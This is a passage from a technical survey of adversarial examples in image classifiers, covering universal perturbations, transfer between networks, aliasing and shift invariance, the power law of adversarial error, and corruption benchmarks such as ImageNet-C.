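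To test the condition, the researchers averaged the boundary's curvature over 100 CIFAR-10 images and found the directions in which it curves most towards the images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed nearly 85% of LeNet's labels on new images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs. This almost matched the earlier method, which needed at least 2,000 images. That method's perturbations also pointed along strongly curved directions, although it does not select for curvature.

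Later curvature measurements by Paiton and colleagues fit this result. The curved subspaces of LeNet and another network overlapped far more than random subspaces do, which would explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. However, the theorem assumes the shared curvature and doesn't explain why separate images, let alone separate networks, should have it.

### Universal perturbations contain less information about the classes

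Ilyas and colleagues proposed that universal perturbations are fragile features too. If so, a new network should learn well from them, and they should transfer well to other networks. Park, Wei and colleagues tested both predictions in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), using ImageNet photographs sorted into ten groups.

They repeated the relabelling experiment with perturbations that push the images towards a chosen class. A ResNet-18 trained on images with ordinary adversarial perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on clean test images. One trained on images with universal perturbations reached 23.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 57.4% when each perturbation had to work on a set of 8 images, and 21.8% when it had to work on 32. Universal perturbations also transferred less often, both to another ResNet-18 and to a VGG-16.

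The low accuracy is surprising, because universal perturbations look more meaningful to people. When magnified, they show shapes such as birds and dog heads, and those regions influence the network most. But a pattern can look meaningful without helping a network recognise the varied members of a class. The training set may also explain part of the difference, because a network can learn to recognise a few repeated perturbations without learning anything about photographs.

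The result bears on the disagreement between Ilyas and colleagues and Shamir and colleagues. A perturbation that is identical for many images can't reflect how the boundary bends around each one, so the 23.2% suggests that some of the information is not tied to particular images. The figure for ordinary perturbations is much higher, so most of the information could still depend on the image, which is consistent with Shamir and colleagues' explanation. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the information depends on the image.

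### Shared data, shared features or shared geometry?

Transfer shows that separately trained networks are sensitive in some of the same directions. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues (2017) observed this directly by looking for perpendicular perturbations whose combinations also cause errors. They found that the resulting subspaces overlap considerably between models. It is harder to explain why the subspaces overlap.

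Training networks on the same kind of data doesn't guarantee that attacks will transfer between them. In an artificial task studied by Stevinson and colleagues, the networks differed only in their random starting weights, and how well attacks transferred depended on how the inputs were related. When inputs varied independently, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When all the classes had a fixed circular order, with neighbours often appearing together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

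The last case follows mathematically because rotating all the feature directions in a hidden layer leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the best perturbation of the input stays the same. In this task, perturbations transferred because the data forced different networks into the same geometry. Photographs contain many such relationships, and the vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues learned similar overlaps between classes from different random starts, with "cat" and "dog" relatively close together, for example.

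Ilyas and colleagues tested the role of features with five architectures. They trained each on the relabelled images made with their ResNet-50, and compared its clean test accuracy with how often the ResNet-50's perturbations misled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. Architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also misled by them more often. Five architectures is a small sample, and similarity to a ResNet-50 could by itself raise both measures. Still, the results of Nakkiran and of Park and colleagues fit the same pattern, in which perturbations transfer less when a new network learns less from them.

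Shared features and shared geometry are therefore better understood as two descriptions of the same thing than as competing explanations. If two networks rely on the same fragile pattern, their logits change steeply in the same direction, and both decision boundaries are close to the images in that direction. The pattern most likely comes from structure in the photographs and their labels, since adversarial examples transfer between networks with different architectures and, in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, between networks trained on different halves of the data.

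But the structure does not have to be a separate fragile pattern in the images. Frei and colleagues proved that shared data and a shared training method can make different networks fail on the same perturbation even when a robust solution exists. Universal perturbations also transfer only partly between networks, so some of each network's sensitivity is specific to that network. This sensitivity may come partly from random starting weights of the kind Melamed and colleagues studied.

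## Why a shift of one pixel can change the answer

The six views explain errors very close to an image, but shifting the whole picture moves it far in input space even when a viewer barely notices. Take a colour image of CIFAR-10 size that is black except for a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 32 pixels tall. Moving the line sideways by one pixel changes 96 values from 1 to 0 and another 96 from 0 to 1, which is an l2 distance of √192, or about 13.9. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, which makes a picture very grainy, typically moves the image just as far. Erasing the line moves it less, by about 9.8.

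*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) attributes errors caused by shifting an image mainly to subsampling, a step in which convolutional networks discard some of the values they compute.

### Convolution, subsampling and aliasing

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in a grid. The filter's responses form another grid, called a feature map. If the picture moves by one pixel, the feature map moves with it and otherwise changes only at the edges. Many networks end by averaging each feature map over all positions, a step called global average pooling. Since moving a map doesn't change its average, a network built only from these parts would give a shifted picture the same logits.

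Most networks also subsample, usually by keeping only every second value along each row and column. This saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the picture. Suppose one row of a feature map is 0, 1, 0, 1. Keeping the first and third values gives 0, 0. If the picture moves by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same positions give 1, 1. The average of the kept values changes from 0 to 1, although the pattern has only shifted.

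If a layer keeps every second value, shifting its input by two pixels only moves the kept values by one place. Any odd shift makes the layer keep the values it previously skipped, as *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) shows for one-dimensional signals.

According to the sampling theorem, sampling avoids this and preserves the signal if the sampling frequency is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. The pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 repeats every two pixels, so it needs at least one sample per pixel, but subsampling takes only one every two pixels. A pattern too fine for the sampling grid turns into a false, coarser one, which is called aliasing. Here, the stripes turn into a uniform area.

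Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, proved that when a feature map meets the condition, its average over the sampled positions doesn't depend on the shift. Feature maps often don't meet it. For example, a filter that responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre produces a single sharp peak, and subsampling by two keeps that peak only if it falls on a sampled position.

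The effect accumulates with depth. After five rounds of keeping every second value, the samples are 32 pixels apart, and exact invariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 32. For InceptionResNetV2, a deep ImageNet network, Azulay and Weiss put the spacing at 60 pixels, so only one in 3,600 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift is guaranteed to leave the output unchanged.

### How often one pixel changes the label

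Azulay and Weiss shifted or enlarged 1,000 ImageNet images by one pixel and counted how often the predicted label changed. They tested six trained networks from the Keras and PyTorch software packages. The first test moved the square crop that the network receives by one pixel diagonally. The second shrank the picture to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels and moved it by one pixel. The third did the same but filled the background by spreading the picture's edge colours outwards. The fourth enlarged the shrunken picture by one pixel instead of moving it.

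| Network | Label changes, shifted crop | Label changes, small picture on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

These rates are high for a shift that was not chosen to mislead the network. An attacker who could pick the worst of several shifts would change the answer more often.

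In the Keras package, the deeper and more modern ResNet50 was much less stable than VGG16. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to repeated subsampling combined with sharper feature maps. When they trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of such networks, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones. VGG16's last feature maps were blurred, which helped keep their averages stable, while the last maps of the modern networks could respond to an object at one position and not at all at another.

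The PyTorch figures weaken this explanation. In PyTorch, the three designs were about equally stable, and ResNet50 changed its label on shifted crops less than half as often as in Keras. Details of training or image preparation seem to matter as much as the design.

### Photographers' habits and the limits of augmentation

The tested networks were trained on randomly placed crops, which included many shifted copies of each picture. Azulay and Weiss argue that this training taught them to ignore shifts only in images that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. When the researchers marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, they found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. A network can fit such pictures without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

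Two experiments support this. In the first, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time when the pictures on the black background were about 220 pixels across, near the input size two of the networks were designed for. When the pictures were about 100 pixels across, the label changed about 30% of the time in the modern networks. The second experiment used only ordinary crops and compared each with its ten nearest training images, using ResNet50's features to measure similarity. The label almost never changed for the crops most similar to their nearest training images, but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least similar.

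Networks' lower confidence on unusual images may be a simpler explanation for part of that difference, because almost any change can alter a low-confidence prediction. Azulay and Weiss found that confidence predicted stability, though apparently less well than similarity to the training images did.

A further experiment compared ResNet50s trained on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of data augmentation. One network trained on pictures that were shrunk and shifted on a black background, and another on pictures that were enlarged and cropped. Each became more stable mainly for the kind of picture it had trained on.

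Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2017 that rotations and translations alone can mislead convolutional networks. According to Azulay and Weiss, Engstrom's group also showed that networks trained with standard augmentation fail on shrunken pictures moved across a black background, and that adding such pictures to the training set helps. Chaman and Dokmanić note that augmentation makes a network more robust to rotations and shifts on average, but some rotations and shifts still cause errors.

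### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before subsampling it, which removes patterns too fine for the new grid. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, showed how to add this blur to modern networks. Many of them subsample with max-pooling, which outputs the largest value in each block. Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps, taking the largest value in a window at every position and then keeping every second result, and blurs the signal between them.

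Zhang's example is the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Ordinary max-pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a shift of one pixel it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, the result is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. The two results still differ, but both now average 0.75.

Zhang measured how often a network gave the same label to two shifted versions of an ImageNet image. Three blurs of increasing strength raised this share for ResNet50 by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. The blurs also raised ordinary accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although they remove detail. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) refines the method by predicting a suitable blur for each location.

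Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found the gain rather small. A one-pixel shift of a small embedded picture still changed the label about 15% of the time. This happens because the blur makes only the averages agree across shifts, and the next ReLU can undo that agreement. In an example adapted from theirs, the blur spreads a single bright pixel into 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Depending on the shift, subsampling gives either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, both with a sum of 8. If the next unit subtracts 5 from each value and replaces negative numbers with zero, the sums become 0 and 1.

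Avoiding subsampling solves the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10, and it was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate (80%) as a similar network with subsampling. However, this approach requires too much computation to be practical for large images.

### Exact invariance to wrap-around shifts

Chaman and Dokmanić's method, adaptive polyphase sampling, still subsamples but chooses which values to keep based on the image. Keeping every second value in both directions allows four possible grids, starting from an even or odd row and an even or odd column. A one-pixel shift only changes which grid holds which values. The method keeps the grid whose values have the largest l2 norm. For the row 0, 1, 0, 1, the choice is between 0, 0 and 1, 1, and the method picks 1, 1 whether or not the row has shifted. Applying a ReLU to the kept values therefore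 gives the same result in both cases.

With this method, ResNets gave the same label after every whole-pixel shift on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without losing accuracy. The invariance holds even before training, but it requires shifts that wrap around, with a column pushed off the right edge reappearing on the left, and convolutions that wrap around the edges in the same way. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the fixed rule for choosing the grid with one the network learns.

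However, objects don't move in whole pixels, and a half-pixel shift produces values that were in none of the four grids. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extends invariance to fractions of a pixel by removing aliasing from both the subsampling and the nonlinear units. It replaces ReLUs, whose sharp corner creates unlimited frequencies, with polynomials. Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, so the network can compute the square on a temporary finer grid and then filter out the excess frequencies.

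Vision transformers need a different treatment, because cutting an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels acts as a convolution that keeps only every sixteenth position along each axis. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) replaces this step with several convolutions that subsample gradually, applying anti-aliasing filters before subsampling. It builds on XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares channels instead of positions. Each comparison sums products over the whole image, so a wrap-around shift leaves the total unchanged.

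The table compares three versions of XCiT-Small on ImageNet, all under wrap-around shifts. In the worst-case column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels along each axis.

| Version | Accuracy | Same label, whole-pixel shift | Same label, half-pixel shift | Worst-case accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
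| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

Only the alias-free version is almost equally stable under whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts, but it took seven times as long to train as the ordinary one. It isn't perfectly stable, because Michaeli and Soudry kept the transformer's usual nonlinear units. Replacing these with polynomials lowered the accuracy of a smaller version from 70.4% to 65.8%.

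Another change requires less training and addresses a different source of sensitivity. VGG-16 has no global average pooling, and its final layers have separate weights for each position. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (April 2026), Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues replaced most of these layers with an average over positions and trained only the new ending. On 160 ImageNet classes, shifts of up to 50 pixels lowered the original network's accuracy by 9 percentage points on average. One variant reduced this drop to 6 points and raised mean accuracy from 64% to 66.4%. Another, which also averages the feature maps of earlier layers, reduced the drop to 5 points, with a mean accuracy of 63.6%.

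Averaging doesn't remove aliasing. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that the accuracy of a small MNIST network with global average pooling rose and fell regularly as the shift grew, recovering whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size.

### What happens when the camera moves

When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. None of the exact guarantees covers this case. Chaman and Dokmanić explain that each layer amplifies the small difference at the edge and spreads it inwards, so a network can lose its invariance even without subsampling.

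In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated such camera movements by taking slightly shifted 224 by 224 crops from a 256 by 256 picture. They used 1,000 ImageNet images in which the object stays fully in view. For each crop, they recorded the predicted label and used the network's internal representation to find the most similar of 1,300 images from the same class. The table shows how often a shift of at most one pixel changed each result.

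| Network | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Most similar image, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

OpenCLIP was trained on two billion captioned images, but its labels were no more stable than those of ResNet50, which was trained only on ImageNet. The comparison is not quite like for like, because Shifman and Weiss evaluated OpenCLIP by comparing images with their nearest neighbours instead of training a final layer. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large image collection without labels, was more stable than both.

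The paper's headline result, that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of images, comes from the last column. That test is strict because several of the 1,300 pictures of the same kind of object may be almost equally similar to the image, and a tiny change can reorder them. The shift changed labels far less often.

The alias-free network was the most stable even though its guarantee doesn't cover these shifts, but its advantage shrank for larger shifts. Among shifts of up to nine pixels, the worst shift changed the alias-free network's label for 12.3% of images, compared with 14.4% for ConvNeXt-L. In Michaeli and Soudry's 2025 test of camera-like shifts of up to six pixels, their alias-free transformer also did better than the other XCiT versions and three standard transformers.

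Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that works with any trained network. It gives every possible smaller crop of the picture a score that depends only on the crop's pixels, then classifies the crop with the highest score. If the camera moves by one pixel, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the winner is usually the same. The score doesn't have to locate the object, and even a fixed random filter works. If the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that some shift of up to Δ pixels changes the network's output is at most

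1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

for crops of k by k pixels from a picture of n by n. With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is about 9%.

In practice, the method reduced DINOv2's worst-case label changes from 6.6% to 1.2%. It also reduced how often a shift changed which image the network picked as most similar, from 37.6% to 4.9%. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4% because the network receives less of each picture. The guarantee weakens quickly for larger shifts and doesn't cover shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

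### Shift invariance can bring adversarial errors closer

Making a network ignore shifts may make it easier to attack with small pixel changes. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with two classes of one image each. One image has a white dot on a grey background, and the other has a black dot on the same background. Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1, and let each image have d pixels.

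If the dot is always in the same place, a linear classifier can use that pixel alone. An attacker then has to turn the dot grey to reach the decision boundary, a distance of 1. If the classifier has to give the same label wherever the dot is, no pixel can count more than another. The best linear classifier weights all pixels equally, so it responds only to their sum, which is 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one. Lowering every pixel by 1/d brings the sum for the white dot to zero. The l2 size of that change is

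√d × 1/d = 1/√d

For a 28 by 28 image this is about 0.036, and the dot still looks white.

Singla and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling learns exactly this linear boundary. In their experiments, a perturbation of size about 1/√d was also enough to change the answer of an ordinary shift-invariant convolutional network. Changing the answer of a fully connected network, which has separate weights for every pixel, took a perturbation of size about 1.

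A classifier can be shift-invariant without being this fragile. Any image with one white dot is at least √2 from any image with one black dot, wherever the dots are. A classifier that compares its input with every shifted version of both images and picks the class of the nearest would be fully shift-invariant and would withstand any perturbation shorter than half that distance, about 0.71. As in the theorem of Vardi and colleagues, a robust solution exists, but training finds a fragile one.

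The cleanest evidence from real images is an MNIST experiment that varied only the padding, the border that a convolutional layer adds around the image. The filter was as large as the image, so without padding it fit in only one position and the network was an ordinary fully connected one. With full wrap-around padding, the filter covered every position. As padding increased, the share of shifted digits that kept their label rose from 18% to 98%, and the networks became easier to attack.

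Singla and colleagues found the same tendency among larger networks. Of the ImageNet convolutional networks they compared, AlexNet was the least shift-invariant and the most resistant to attacks. But AlexNet differs from the others in many ways, and they used ten-step PGD, a fairly weak attack, in several of these comparisons.

They also found a case where the shift-invariant convolutional network is more robust than the fully connected one. Each class contained sine and cosine waves of certain frequencies. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifting adds no new directions to the data. Fooling the convolutional network took a perturbation of length 0.25 to 0.33, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for the fully connected one. When random perpendicular vectors replaced the waves, the convolutional network became the less robust one, with perturbations of 0.02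 to 0.03 compared with 0.06 to 0.11. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance does harm when the shifted copies leave less room for a boundary between the classes.

A single method is therefore unlikely to fix both kinds of error. Adversarial training within 8/255 covers distances of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10, far shorter than the 13.9 of the shifted line, and removing aliasing doesn't move the boundary out of reach of small pixel changes. Shift tolerance and adversarial robustness may conflict less if a network has to ignore only small shifts. In the dot example, a linear classifier that tolerates one-pixel shifts in any direction can spread its weight over nine pixels instead of all 784, which puts the boundary at a distance of 1/3 instead of 0.036. Singla and colleagues suggest removing invariances that a task doesn't need.

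## Whether sensitivity grows at the same rate in different models and tasks

The views described so far concern where errors lie, but networks can also be compared by how fast errors accumulate as a perturbation grows. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, found that when perturbations are very small, doubling their size roughly doubles the number of errors in every classifier they tried. They took this as a clue to the cause of adversarial examples. The rule is well supported, but it follows from such weak assumptions that it can't be used to choose between the competing explanations.

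### A power law for very small perturbations

Cubuk and colleagues define adversarial error as accuracy on clean images minus accuracy under attack. For a small l-infinity size ε, they found

adversarial error ≈ Aε^B

The constant A sets the level of the error, and the exponent B sets how fast the error grows with ε. Doubling ε doubles the error if B is 1 and quadruples it if B is 2.

| Images | Classifiers | Attack | Exponent B |
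|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Inception, ResNet and NASNet networks, two of them adversarially trained | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32-layer ResNet | FGSM | 0.99 |
| MNIST | Linear, fully connected and convolutional | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| MNIST, shuffled labels | Fully connected | FGSM | 1.2 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | PGD, 20 steps | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | As in the first row | Least likely class | 1.8 to 2.2 |
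| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Various | Least likely class | 1.8 to 2.5 |

The MNIST figures come from thousands of networks with randomly chosen designs. In the experiment with shuffled labels, the experimenters trained a network to memorise digits with random labels, then attacked it on those same images. The rule can therefore hold even when a network has learned nothing that applies to new images. The results in the last two rows come from a different one-step attack, which moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

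On ImageNet, the rule held for perturbations with ε below 0.2 brightness steps, a change too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image file. FGSM at 0.2 steps still lowered the accuracy of the ImageNet networks by 10 to 25 percentage points. The error levels off at much larger perturbation sizes.

### From logit gaps to an error rate

An attack changes the label when another logit overtakes the highest one. Let Δ be the gap between the two highest logits on the clean image. If the logits respond linearly, the attack closes this gap at a steady rate g, and the label changes at

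smallest successful ε = Δ / g

The full version calculates one such threshold for each wrong class and uses the lowest. Cubuk and colleagues simplified it by considering only the runner-up class, which became the prediction in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks for ε below 50 brightness steps. They also replaced each image's own rate with the dataset average. On MNIST, the linear formula with individual rates closely predicted the true thresholds when these were small. Predictions from the averaged version were less accurate but still strongly correlated with the true thresholds.

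With a single rate g, an attack of size ε succeeds on every image whose gap is below gε. The error rate is then the share of images with gaps that small. If p(0) is the density of gaps at zero,

adversarial error ≈ p(0) · g · ε

So B is 1 and A is p(0) · g. Suppose that 5% of images have a gap below 1, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the attack closes the gap by 10 for each brightness step. An ε of 0.05 closes gaps of up to 0.5 and causes errors on 2.5% of the images, and doubling ε to 0.1 closes gaps of up to 1 and raises the errors to 5%.

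This only works if the probability density of the gap between the two highest logits stays above zero as the gap shrinks to zero. To show that it does, Cubuk and colleagues treated the logits as independent random draws from one distribution, so nothing keeps the two highest apart. Small gaps between the highest and third-highest logits are rarer because the second-highest must also fit between them. In general, when the gap Δ between the highest and j-th highest logits is small, its density is proportional to Δ^(j−2), which is constant for j = 2.

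For example, suppose ten logits are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The largest two are within 0.01 of each other in 9.6% of draws and within 0.005 in 4.9%, so halving the limit roughly halves the share of draws. For the largest and third-largest logits, the same change cuts the share to about a quarter, from 0.43% to 0.11%.

In trained networks, the gap to the runner-up followed this distribution almost exactly near zero. For lower-ranked classes, the exponents rose as predicted but were usually not whole numbers, probably because real logits are correlated. Cubuk and colleagues interpret the many near-ties as inherent uncertainty in neural networks' predictions.

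The averaged rate g is the roughest part of the derivation. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that how much an attack changes a logit gap depends quadratically on the gap's original size, so images with large gaps respond more strongly. This matters little for the smallest perturbations, which affect only images with tiny gaps, but it could change the shape of the curve at larger perturbations.

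### Why an exponent near 1 says little about networks

Any classifier has an exponent of 1 if the distances from test images to its decision boundary are spread smoothly down to zero, even if it isn't a neural network or doesn't have independent logits. The number of images within a narrow strip beside the boundary is then proportional to the strip's width. Most classifiers that make some errors on clean images meet this condition, because their boundary passes through a region that contains images.

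The rule fails when there is an empty margin. On Tanay and Griffin's black and white half-images, a linear classifier would have no adversarial errors until ε was nearly large enough to turn the whole right half grey. The measured exponents therefore show that there is no such margin between the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and these classifiers' boundaries. An exponent of 1.2 or 1.3 probably means that moderately small gaps are more common than tiny ones, which makes the error grow slightly faster than ε.

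Robust and fragile networks differ in the constant A. The measurements by Paiton and colleagues, described under the fifth view, allow a rough check. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of about 90.8%, judging by its accuracy along the tenth direction at the two shortest distances. Along the first direction, it lost about 4.5 percentage points at an l2 distance of 0.1, 11 at 0.25, 25 at 0.5 and 55 at 1, so the loss grew nearly in proportion to the distance. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 4.6 brightness steps. The ResNet-50 with ordinary training lost at least 32 points at a distance of 0.1, about seven times as many. The smallest of these losses is imprecise because only 100 images were tested, but the difference between the two networks is far too large to be due to sampling error.

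The power law also predicts robustness poorly at the perturbation sizes usually tested. At 0.2 brightness steps, an ordinary NASNet-A had a lower adversarial error than two adversarially trained Inception networks, but the Inception networks were much more robust to larger perturbations.

Widening the logit gaps doesn't necessarily lower A. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes every gap ten times as wide, which divides p(0) by ten, but the same perturbation then shrinks the gaps ten times as much. Cubuk and colleagues tried to widen the gaps by penalizing uncertain predictions during training. Small gaps became rarer and the networks resisted direct attacks better, but they did not become significantly more resistant to perturbations computed on another network. One possible reason is the problem Croce and Hein described, in which large logits make the attacker's gradient round to zero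 while the boundary stays close.

### The exponent near 2

Cubuk and colleagues reported the exponents of 1.8 to 2.5 for the least-likely-class attack without deriving them. Their formula for lower-ranked logits doesn't explain these values, since it would give an exponent of 9 if the attack had to raise the lowest of ten logits to the top.

A simpler explanation is that adversarial error is a net loss of accuracy. FGSM pushes every image away from its correct label, so images that were already wrong stay wrong. The least-likely-class attack doesn't use the correct label, so where the top two classes are nearly tied, it may push the image toward either one, correcting some wrong answers as well as introducing new errors. If right and wrong answers are equally common at the boundary, as they should be when a small shift of the boundary wouldn't improve accuracy, the gains and losses proportional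 to ε cancel, and the remaining loss grows like ε².

By the same reasoning, very small random noise should lower accuracy in proportion to the square of its size. Cubuk and colleagues didn't test random noise, but doing so would be an easy way to check this explanation.

### Are depth and dimension irrelevant?

Cubuk and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the large number of images with small logit gaps. They conclude that neither network depth nor high data dimension is the cause, since the same power law appears in a linear classifier and in datasets with very different numbers of pixels.

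The conclusion about depth is sound, at least in the sense that a classifier can be fragile without being deep, but the conclusion about dimension doesn't follow, because dimension can change A while B stays at 1. Under an l-infinity limit, g is the sum of the absolute slopes of the logit gap over all pixel values. If this sum grows like the square root of the number of values, as it did on the enlarged images of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, an image with four times as many values has twice the A and the same exponent. The theorems of the third view also limit how far away errors can be, which constrains A. The power law doesn't contradict these dimension-based views, because it describes a different quantity.

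### Noise, blur and fog across architectures

Corruptions that nobody designed to mislead a network allow a different comparison. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the benchmark that Ford and colleagues used. For each of the 15 corruptions, they added up a network's error rates over the five levels of severity and divided the total by AlexNet's. Because a more accurate network starts with fewer errors, they also calculated a relative score from the errors that the corruption adds:

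relative error = (added error of the network) / (added error of AlexNet)

The table gives averages over the 15 corruptions.

| Network | Clean error rate | Error compared with AlexNet | Added error compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
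| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, but corruption adds slightly more errors for ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. In their results, however, corruption adds a fifth fewer errors for ResNeXt-101 than for AlexNet, so the finding is not a general rule. Clean accuracy also doesn't fully determine the added error, since DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but corruption adds fewer errors for it.

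The relative score also penalizes accurate networks, which have more accuracy to lose. AlexNet starts at 56.5% accuracy and ResNet-50 at 76.1%, so if both lose about the same number of points, the share of its accuracy that ResNet-50 loses is roughly a quarter smaller.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures how often a model's predicted label changes between neighbouring frames of a slowly changing picture. When the picture was gradually rescaled, ResNet-18's label changed for 15.6% of neighbouring frame pairs. VGG networks did worse than ResNets on ImageNet-C but could be at least as stable on these sequences, so the ranking of architectures depends on how the image is changed.

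### Predicting corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for a more general rule by training more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and comparing each model's accuracy on ordinary test data and on changed data. They plotted Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the transformation the second view uses to turn an error rate into a distance. For many kinds of change, the points fell close to a straight line. The table shows R², the share of the variation the line accounts for.

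| Change to the test data | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected pictures | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10, independent Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise that varies like the images | 0.93 |
| Satellite pictures from later years | 0.984 |
| Estimating the pose of rendered objects under new lighting and textures | 0.975 |

Robustness to fog rises with clean accuracy in much the same way across models with different architectures, training times and numbers of training images. The main exception to this pattern is independent Gaussian noise, the corruption that matters most to the geometric explanations.

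A simple model accounts for both results. Suppose two classes are Gaussian clouds with the same spread in every direction, and a linear classifier separates them. Its accuracy is Φ(m/s), where m is the distance from a class average to the boundary and s is the spread. If the class averages are closer together or the spread is larger in the changed data, m/s shrinks by the same factor for every classifier, apart from a random term that becomes negligible in high dimensions. If that factor is 0.7, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy falls to 87.5%, and one with 99% falls to 94.8%.

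Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, but independent noise adds the same amount of variation in every direction. This hurts classifiers that rely on directions in which the images hardly vary. In the fourth view's example, the signs of x₁ and of x₁ + 20x₂ have the same accuracy on clean points. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each value, the first makes almost no errors because its boundary is ten standard deviations away, but the second errs about 31% of the time. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, most of the linear trend returned, as the model predicts.

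The linear relationship doesn't always hold for other changes. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared about 200 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial changes often behaves differently from robustness to natural ones. Miller and colleagues also expect the relationship to fail when an adversary who knows the models chooses the change, since equally accurate models can differ greatly under attack.

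### A common rule after training on heavy corruption

Networks do become alike under one extreme condition, when their training images are heavily corrupted. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced randomly chosen pixels in every training image with noise but kept the correct labels. People can't recognise the pictures when 80% of the pixels are replaced, but fully connected networks trained on them still correctly classified about 70% or more of the clean test images in MNIST and two similar datasets.

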